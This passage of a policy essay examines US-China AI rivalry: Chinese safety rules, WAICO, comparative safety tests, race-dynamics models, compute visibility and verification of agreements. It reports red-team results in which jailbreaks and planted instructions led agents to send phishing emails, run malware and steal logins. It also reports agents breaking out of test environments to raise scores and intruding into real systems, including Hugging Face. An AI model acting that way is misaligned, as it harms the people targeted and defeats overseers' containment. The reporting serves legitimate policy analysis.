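Some of that advice is becoming firmer. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Chinese regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments but don't require the annual audits that Illinois will require. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the research organisation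 Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes plans for eight further standards on agents, six of them within a year or two.

Chinese officials and Western researchers may use similar words for different concerns, though. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China Media Project warns Western researchers against assuming that Chinese officials who use it share their fears. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but left unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about the flaws in model design that concern Western safety researchers. AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

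A sceptic could say much the same of Washington, where Donald Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Neither government has a settled view, and some people in each take these risks more seriously than their leader does.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has an international body through which its approach could spread. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the agreement promises to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

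SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's three priorities as building members' ability to use AI, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations, so safety is not its main focus. WAICO has a council that makes decisions, a secretariat that carries them out, and the power to create working groups. SESEC leaves open whether members will develop their own rules or adopt Chinese ones. Beijing seems to hope for common rules, since TC260's framework names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards.

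Members could adopt Chinese safety tests without a vote. A ministry that trains its officials in Shanghai and buys a Chinese system would probably use the tests that come with it, particularly if it has no testers of its own. Most members have limited technical capacity. But three members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, depend on American chips, so they have reason to keep their rules compatible with both sides.

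Washington has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI declaration that they cannot belong to both camps, according to Caixin Global. If it enforces this warning, safety rules could diverge most sharply in third countries, among governments that had no strong view and adopted the rules of whichever side supplied their computers.

### What the tests found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, is the best-known comparison of model behaviour. It covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference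 models.

The testers also tried to hijack agents by planting instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

An 86-point gap is too large to dismiss, but it covers only one Chinese company. The comparison may also have been uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' services. But the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public, so CAISI probably tested those two through the companies' services, and they may have had protective filters that DeepSeek's models lacked. CAISI also had instructions to assess "adversary" AI, and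 the Commerce Secretary used the results to advertise American products. In CAISI's favour, anyone can download R1-0528 and repeat the test.

Anthropic also cites a count showing that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It further cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did. Publication is a poor guide to how much testing is done. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes assessments by CAICT, a government think tank, for which Chinese companies can register, and a lab might take part without publishing a report of its own. The Kimi result is better evidence because it measures the model's behavior. Anthropic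 competes with all of these labs, but Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The same state-affiliated think tank that plays down loss of control reported that most coding models it evaluated lacked adequate safeguards against hacking.

DeepSeek's models don't seem to have improved since. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

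GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop working cyberattacks. Kimi K3, released a month later, was no stricter about cyberattacks. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting one, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

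The gap has narrowed most clearly in how companies handle hacking risks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. In October Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related material from both the training data and the practice environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear whether the removal worked, since a model that writes excellent code has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

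Progress elsewhere is more uneven. Concordia AI tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In its report for early 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China.

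### From separation to different standards

The usual argument is that separation reduces contact between the two countries, less contact leads to different safety standards, and different standards make everyone less safe.

Contact between the US and Chinese governments has grown even as chip controls have tightened. In February 2025, two months after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China set up its self-described counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists met at the Royal Society in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November, days after a new rule on remote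 access to chips, and Trump said that both wanted some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

The dispute affects how each side interprets what the other says, and separation seems to have reduced trust more than it has reduced meetings. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic had spent the spring campaigning for tighter chip controls, so Chinese officials had an obvious reason to suspect a safety proposal from the same company.

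The second step has a timing problem. When the chip controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, neither country had safety rules for advanced general-purpose AI. China's controls on political content are much older and did not result from export policy. Both countries developed almost all their other safety standards during the separation, and the texts became more similar. TC260's first framework, in September 2024, already mentioned AI that might replicate itself and seek power. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, and the third added examples of models misbehaving in tests.

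Testing has been less steady. CAICT's safety benchmark covered topics such as power-seeking by models in April 2024, but its update in early 2025 reported only on hallucination, as Jeffrey Ding found in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. AI Safety in China reports that a new version in February 2026 extended the benchmark to frontier risks. The narrower 2025 update coincided with the excitement over DeepSeek's R1, when Beijing was pushing hard for growth through AI. This suggests that domestic priorities matter at least as much as foreign contact.

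Shared dangers explain the convergence better. The third framework describes models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. This matches the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials could learn from it without meeting OpenAI because the companies had disclosed it. They can still learn this way if the two countries use different chips, but only while companies disclose their accidents.

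Fear of hacking has led both governments to turn to export controls, which has deepened the separation between the two ecosystems. Washington imposed export licences on Anthropic's strongest models in June, and in October Beijing drafted controls that would ban the sale abroad of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

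Separation could still weaken Chinese safety work in ways unrelated to contact. Testing takes compute, and a lab with too few chips to serve its customers may be reluctant to use any for red-teaming. A lab that hopes to sell to American banks also has a commercial incentive to fix the problems CAISI finds, and would lose that incentive if Washington banned its models. Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

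### From different standards to more risk

Some differences between Chinese and American AI standards do not affect the other country's safety. For example, a Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square does not make Americans more likely to die in a pandemic. Shared standards could also be too weak to keep people safe. If China's safety rules were weaker and the United States dropped its own to match, risk would rise even though the two countries' standards had converged.

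A weaker standard on misuse in one country can affect others, mainly through open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own machines can remove its safeguards. A Carnegie Endowment commentary notes that TC260's second framework recognised that criminals could use open models to build malicious ones, but proposed only vague countermeasures. The third framework acknowledges that developers cannot fix every copy of a published model at once.

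American safeguards are therefore useful only for a short time, because open models catch up. A ban on foreign access to American models has the same weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Open models lag further behind on harder tasks. In 41 tests, the open model Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on a target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so in 20 of the tests on average.

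How much harm this does depends on who gains access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice between withholding and publishing a model, and starts from the fact that people denied one model look for another. Suppose a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year. Publishing the model then raises the chance that the group has the ability after t years by

e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates for gaining access to a model's capabilities without publication are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or distil models, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Publication therefore raises the attackers' chance of having access after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. On these numbers, a Chinese release helps defenders more than attackers. In one real case, Hugging Face staff turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help.

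Unskilled attackers, by contrast, have almost no other way to get such a model, so their chance of getting one rises by nearly 100 percentage points. Built-in safeguards might deter this group, since many of them wouldn't know how to retrain a model to remove them. The jailbreak results are therefore more important than they first appear, because if a published prompt defeats DeepSeek's safeguards, those safeguards won't stop amateurs either. Commey's rates are assumptions, however, and in the full model any policy from strict control to unrestricted release can come out best, depending on the inputs.

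The argument for openness is much weaker in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often fix it within days, but no one can protect people from a new virus that quickly. Such a virus would endanger China as much as the United States, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, though he doubts that Beijing would make and keep strong commitments.

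Self-interest should therefore push Chinese labs to act on biology first, since criminals can direct a cyberattack at foreigners more precisely than an epidemic. So far the labs have done the reverse. Moonshot and Z.ai have held back on hacking, after American models caused alarm there, while GLM-5.2 remained weaker than its American rivals on biology. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model threatened Chinese infrastructure. No biological demonstration has had a comparable effect, and it would be dangerous to wait for one before aligning standards.

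Loss of control can also begin in a strictly regulated country. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British test environment in August. The immediate cause in both cases was a failure to contain a model during testing, which better refusals of harmful requests would not have fixed.

### Whether a close race weakens safety work

Rivalry might lower safety standards in both countries even if those standards didn't diverge. Anthropic worries that a close race would tempt companies to skip precautions and could make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is part of its case for a large American lead.

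American politics provides some support. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and argued that constraints would benefit only China. Anthropic has weakened its pause commitments in the third version of its safety policy, a "walk-back" that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse.

But officials and lawmakers haven't always behaved as the argument predicts. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June and seemed to match the agent skills of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The administration was holding back the two strongest American models when the race looked closest. Illinois passed its audit law a few weeks later.

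Being close behind the leaders can also make a lab more careful. A lab whose models trail by two years can publish almost anything without adding danger, because stronger models are already available. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of hacking ability makes sense only for a company that might otherwise do so. If chip controls pushed Chinese labs far behind, they would have less incentive to develop such precautions, although their models would also be less dangerous.

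A lead over China does not end the race among American AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete mainly with one another, and each would still fear losing customers to the other two if every Chinese lab closed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed the model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The American industry could have spent three of those months on extra testing and stayed ahead of DeepSeek, but no single company could count on its American rivals to wait.

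In ChinAI, Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much ability matters. Ding treats the question as open, which seems right. A lead gives a careful developer time if it wants to use it, but could also persuade a careless government that it has nothing to fear. Anthropic's argument holds only if Washington turns a longer lead into slower releases or stricter tests, and after the September summit Trump still said his aim was to outpace China.

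## What each side can see of the other's progress

Washington can use a lead over China to slow AI releases only if it knows how big the lead is. Beijing, which is behind, can't judge an American offer of restraint without some idea of what American labs already have.

Mutual visibility is how well each side can judge the other's model capabilities, compute and intentions, including how carefully it tests. In 2026, outsiders could judge Chinese models fairly well, Chinese compute badly and Chinese intentions worst of all. A split would make compute much harder to judge but might not affect how well outsiders can judge models.

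### Where the information comes from

| Channel | What it mainly reveals | Effect of a split |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and published weights | What models can do, and how | Small, unless labs or governments stop publication |
| Chip sales and customs data | Compute | Large, because domestic chips cross no border |
| Cloud records | Compute, and who is training | Large once Chinese customers rent only at home |
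| Staff moves and conferences | Methods, plans, attitudes to safety | Moderate, through visa rules and suspicion |
| Satellite images | Buildings and power supply | The pictures stay the same but get harder to interpret |
| Intelligence | All of these | More demand for it, and less to check it against |

Published weights are the best source on a model's capabilities. American government testers can download a DeepSeek model and attack it for weeks. Chinese researchers can only send questions to a closed American model, through accounts that the American companies try to block, so American capabilities are harder to assess than Chinese ones.

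AI Futures Project points out that a rival can learn about a model by talking to it, by reading its model card (the document a developer publishes alongside it) and by hiring the people who built it. In its view, these leaks explain why all the big companies in both countries were within about a year of each other. A split would slow the spread of methods between countries more than within them, because visa rules and security checks can stop researchers from moving between Beijing and San Francisco but not between two labs in the same city.

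Tests of a published model can also understate what it can do, because other developers keep improving it. Jin and colleagues found that the best retrained versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. Such tests also leave out models that a lab has finished but not released.

Compute is different because most of the evidence about it comes from trade. In Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints, a government can use a hub both to watch others and to shut them out, but customers who are shut out stop leaving records to watch. That loss of records has already begun with Nvidia's H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for it while they built their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military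 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fewer orders also mean less sales data for checking that guess.

The November rule on remote access could give US officials more information about Chinese use of rented chips for a while, because licence applications must name the customer and the chips. Cloud providers publish nothing about these rentals. But if officials refuse most applications, the customers will move to data centres in China, which file nothing with the US government.

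### Ten thousand chips from Nvidia, or from Huawei

If a Chinese company installs 10,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia has an invoice for them and TSMC has a record of the wafers. There is also an export licence or, if someone smuggled the chips, a false declaration somewhere along the route. The published estimates of smuggling use records like these, and analysts can compare the estimated totals with Nvidia's reported revenue.

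If the company buys 10,000 Huawei chips instead, SMIC makes the processors, a Chinese firm may make the memory, and a lorry delivers the lot. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells. Foreigners can count the chipmaking machines that SMIC has imported and take apart a few sample chips. The machines set a ceiling on output, but the number of working chips depends on the yield, which SMIC keeps secret. For a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size in Huawei's 950, the usual formula gives

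0.1 defects per cm²: e^(−0.4) ≈ 67% of dies work

0.3 defects per cm²: e^(−1.2) ≈ 30% of dies work

These defect rates are illustrative, but an analyst who can't distinguish between them can't tell whether Huawei makes a given number of chips or more than twice as many. As Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones, outsiders will also lose track of how many chipmaking machines China has.

Satellites can see both clusters, or at least the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Power is a decent guide to compute only if the analyst knows what is inside. With Matsuoka's figures of 1.4 kilowatts per Nvidia GB300 and 30% for overheads, a 100-megawatt site could run

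100,000 ÷ (1.4 × 1.3) ≈ 55,000 chips

Rhodium Group calculated that Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a slightly older Nvidia system to do the same work. If that ratio holds, the same site would do the work of about 22,000. If the hall is one of China's many idle ones, the figure is close to zero. The photographs might look much the same in all three cases.

### How far the estimates differ

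Smuggling alone makes China's total AI computing power very uncertain. With everything else held fixed, the total at the end of 2025 varies from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents across Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. Analysts also disagree about how to rate Huawei's chips.

The 2026 estimates of the capability gap look closer together, at roughly six to eight months. Estimates vary partly because Chinese models lag further on hard tasks than on narrow ones.

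All these figures compare released models. If an American lab holds back its best model for six months and a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, a measured gap of six months means a true gap of a year. A Chinese lab could also be holding models back, which would make the true gap smaller.

Evidence up to mid-2026 mostly shows Chinese labs becoming more open, though their progress would be harder to see if they stopped publishing. Jin and colleagues describe Z.ai and Moonshot moving from mixed strategies to more open ones, and Alibaba releasing more than 100 open-weight models in a single family in 2024. They also counted forks, the copies of a code project that developers make to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The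 rise was sharpest around the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues think restrictions make open models more valuable, because nobody abroad can switch them off. The timing is consistent with this, although Chinese models were also getting better in those years and would have attracted more developers anyway. Either way, separation in chips has so far coincided with more openness in models.

Hacking is the exception, because Z.ai, Moonshot and Beijing have all begun to hold back hacking abilities. These precautions are sensible, but they make China's progress harder for outsiders to judge. If a tester finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro is poor at hacking, that shows only what Moonshot chose to publish and very little about what Moonshot or the Chinese military could build.

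### A race in which ignorance is safer

Using a small model of a race to build the first powerful AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that rivals can behave less sensibly when they can see each other's progress.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

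Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If the range of capability, µ, is 4, that point is a quarter of the range and usually won't change who wins. If µ is 1, a reckless team can beat almost anyone.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The temptation disappears when the gain equals the loss:

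se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Teams therefore take more care when skill matters more, and less when they hate each other or have many rivals. If each team knows only its own capability x, the answer becomes x/(en − e + 1), and weak teams gamble while strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. (Safety never goes above 1 in any of these cases.) For two teams, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

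| µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the third row, letting the teams see each other's capabilities nearly triples the danger. When capabilities are private, only a weak team cuts corners, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. When they are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are closely matched. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², but the chance that they are closely matched falls only as 1/µ.

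The model supports secrecy less than its summary suggests. Risk is lowest in the column where teams don't know their own strength, but no trade policy could keep OpenAI or DeepSeek from knowing what its own models can do. A split could at most move the two countries from "both know both" to "each knows only its own". That move lowers the risk in the second and third rows, makes no difference in the first, and raises the risk in the fourth, where the teams are less hostile.

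### When the result reverses

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how much a lead in capability affects who wins the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the older one. In the main example, with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. At m = 6, a side with a lead of 0.1, about 7% of the range, wins 65% of the time.

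When luck matters a lot, a state that finds its rival right behind it has no reason to panic, because it would gain little by cutting corners. It still benefits from learning that a rival is too far away to worry about. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes the finding that revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

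Anthropic and Ding in effect disagree about whether AI is that kind of race. If AI can soon build its own successors, a lead of a few months might decide the race, and it would be dangerous for both governments to know they are level. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, m is low and both governments should want to see more of each other's progress. People who expect a sudden takeoff therefore have the most reason to worry about visibility, yet they are often the ones asking for transparency between the two countries. They can still defend transparency, because no one can enforce an agreement without it, and an agreement would change the game that the model describes.

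Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries kept publishing. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would finish, and they had stopped publishing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race, while doubt leaves neither side sure of winning.

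The models agree much less about what a country does when it learns that it is behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, a distant laggard gives up, as most states did under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. China is very capable and its relations with the United States are tense, so it may not show that restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a game are not national leaders, but the result is a reason to doubt that proof of a big American lead would make China more cautious.

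Beliefs about the other side's character may matter more than beliefs about its capabilities. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), once companies doubt that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium may end in a ruinous race. Test scores can't settle that doubt, and a split would reduce the meetings and staff moves through which people learn whether their rivals are rational.

### Missiles, Sputnik and DeepSeek

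The usual argument for letting rivals see each other's progress is that those who can't see it prepare for the worst. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The missile gap is the standard example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States began its build-up because it could not see how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but this explains less of the build-up than people tend to assume. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning the true Soviet number.

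Sputnik can support arguments for or against rivals seeing each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to show that public knowledge of a close race is dangerous, because the Soviet launch in October 1957 pushed Washington to hurry its own satellite into orbit four months later. But Washington had underestimated the Soviet programme until then, and would have been less shocked if it had followed the programme month by month.

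The modern case is DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024. In the accompanying technical report, the company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, and Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

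Much of the alarm was about the $6 million, which investors compared with American companies' total budgets even though it was the price of a single run. According to AI Futures Project, later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek had managed it by buying a large number of chips just before the controls took effect. The $1.6 billion covers more than that run and is nearer to what the company had spent on all its servers.

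DeepSeek is a poor example of hidden capabilities. The weights were public, and the misleading figure had been public for a month with its caveat attached. Outsiders couldn't see DeepSeek's stock of chips, and they misjudged it. Openness then helped to correct the mistake, because anyone could test R1. Comparisons suggested that Western models of the same period probably gave better performance for their price. The error about Soviet missiles, by contrast, took about four years to correct.

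It is hard to show that the scare made AI less safe. The best hint that it did is that CAICT's safety benchmark in China became narrower soon afterwards.

The formal models leave out this problem. Their players may lack information, but they are never wrong about the range of possibilities, and the models include no agency, such as an air force, whose budget depends on the answer. This is the best reason to prefer visibility despite Armstrong and colleagues' result. A split would also remove the wrong information. If Chinese labs keep publishing, both governments will still know that their models are close, which is alarming. But they will lose sight of each other's compute, which determines whether a lagging country can keep up and might give the leader some reassurance.

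### Checking an agreement when the chips differ

Some bargains depend on both sides agreeing how far ahead the leader is. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in return. When the prize for coming first is large, this prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Each government would need a good estimate of the gap, and the leader would have to check that the laggard had kept its promise.

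Suppose the two governments agreed on something simpler, a limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would need a common unit for different chips, and published ratings differ widely. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need 200,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips by Epoch AI's rating, but fewer than 100,000 by the higher rating that Tom's Hardware reported. Negotiators could agree on a rating, but they would have to negotiate again for each new chip, and each government would want a low rating for its own.

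Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips had been used for. A chip can keep a log of its work and sign it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, but the log is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, and American officials would be unlikely to trust Huawei either. If both countries used the same design, their engineers could examine it together, and each country would want it to be sound. With two designs, Nvidia and Huawei would each have to show their most valuable secrets to the other country's government.

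Another approach is to rerun part of the training and see whether the result matches the developer's records. This goes wrong for a dull reason, which is rounding. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers changes the answer. With three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

Nvidia's and Huawei's chips break up large additions differently, and training repeats such additions an enormous number of times. An American inspector who repeated a Chinese training run on Nvidia hardware would therefore get slightly different numbers even if the developer had been honest. The inspector could accept small differences, which could let some cheating go undetected, or use Huawei chips, which would require trusting those chips.

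These difficulties don't rule out an agreement. Inspectors counted American and Soviet missiles despite their different designs. Electricity meters work with any chip, and inspectors inside a data centre would know which kind it used, so they could avoid the 2.5-fold error that a satellite analyst might make. But counting is not enough for AI, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next, whereas a missile in a silo has only one use. Inspectors would also have to check how the chips were being used, and differences in hardware hinder those checks more than they hinder counting.

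### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments' agreement so far is much more modest. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng settled the outline on 20 September 2026. They wanted a formal dialogue, an emergency line for AI incidents, and protocols that would give both sides a shared view of the main risks, such as runaway agents and hackers who work for no government, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of a round of trade negotiations.

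Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American version is almost the same but calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither text explains which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

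On 10 November Bessent said that the two governments expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit he said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that promise. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a November session of the dialogue or a working channel.

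The design is better than its vagueness suggests. In the race models, it is risky for close rivals to compare their strength, but a government can describe how it tests for biological risks, or warn that an agent has escaped, without revealing how good its best model is. Each side knows least about the other's safety practice, and sharing this kind of information about it doesn't depend on the two sides using the same chips.

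The separation is never complete, since a report that an agent has broken into a bank also shows what the agent can do, and a government might keep quiet for that reason. Warnings can also be misread. The newsletter essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one country regards as reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another, and that diplomatic contact can't entirely remove the danger.

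The channel also depends on governments finding out what their own companies are doing. One test case is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which Bessent blamed on OpenAI's management. The victim was an American company, so it isn't clear that Washington would have had to call Beijing. But if the AI agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether it was an accident, and American officials could have told it only what OpenAI had told them.

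## Whether separation makes war cheaper and more likely

The incident channel covers accidents, but a deliberate war, most likely over Taiwan, is the larger danger. Many people argue that trade deters such a war because of the economic losses the war would cause. If they are right, each layer of the AI stack that splits weakens that deterrent a little by reducing those losses.

Part of a war's cost has nothing to do with trade. Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *If China Attacks Taiwan*, consider a failed invasion that costs China about 100,000 troops and causes about 100,000 casualties in Taiwan, half of them civilians. China would suffer its losses even if it had never sold anything abroad. The same goes for sunken ships, the risk of nuclear escalation and the danger to a government that has staked its legitimacy on winning. If F stands for all of these, and T for the losses that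 depend on economic ties, such as lost exports, missing components and sanctions, then

total cost of war = F + T

Separation reduces only T, and it does so by moving part of the loss into peacetime, where it no longer deters war. For example, a chip designer that has already lost its Chinese customers has no sales to them left to lose if war begins.

### What a war or a blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war that draws in the United States and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off for a year. The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. As a percentage of GDP, the losses are:

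| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6 | −5.3 |
| Taiwan | −40 | −12.5 |
| China | −11 | −8.9 |
| United States | −6.6 | −3.2 |

Some other countries would lose a larger share of GDP than either the United States or China. In the war scenario, GDP falls by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan. The European Union loses 10.9%, which *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) puts at US$2 trillion.

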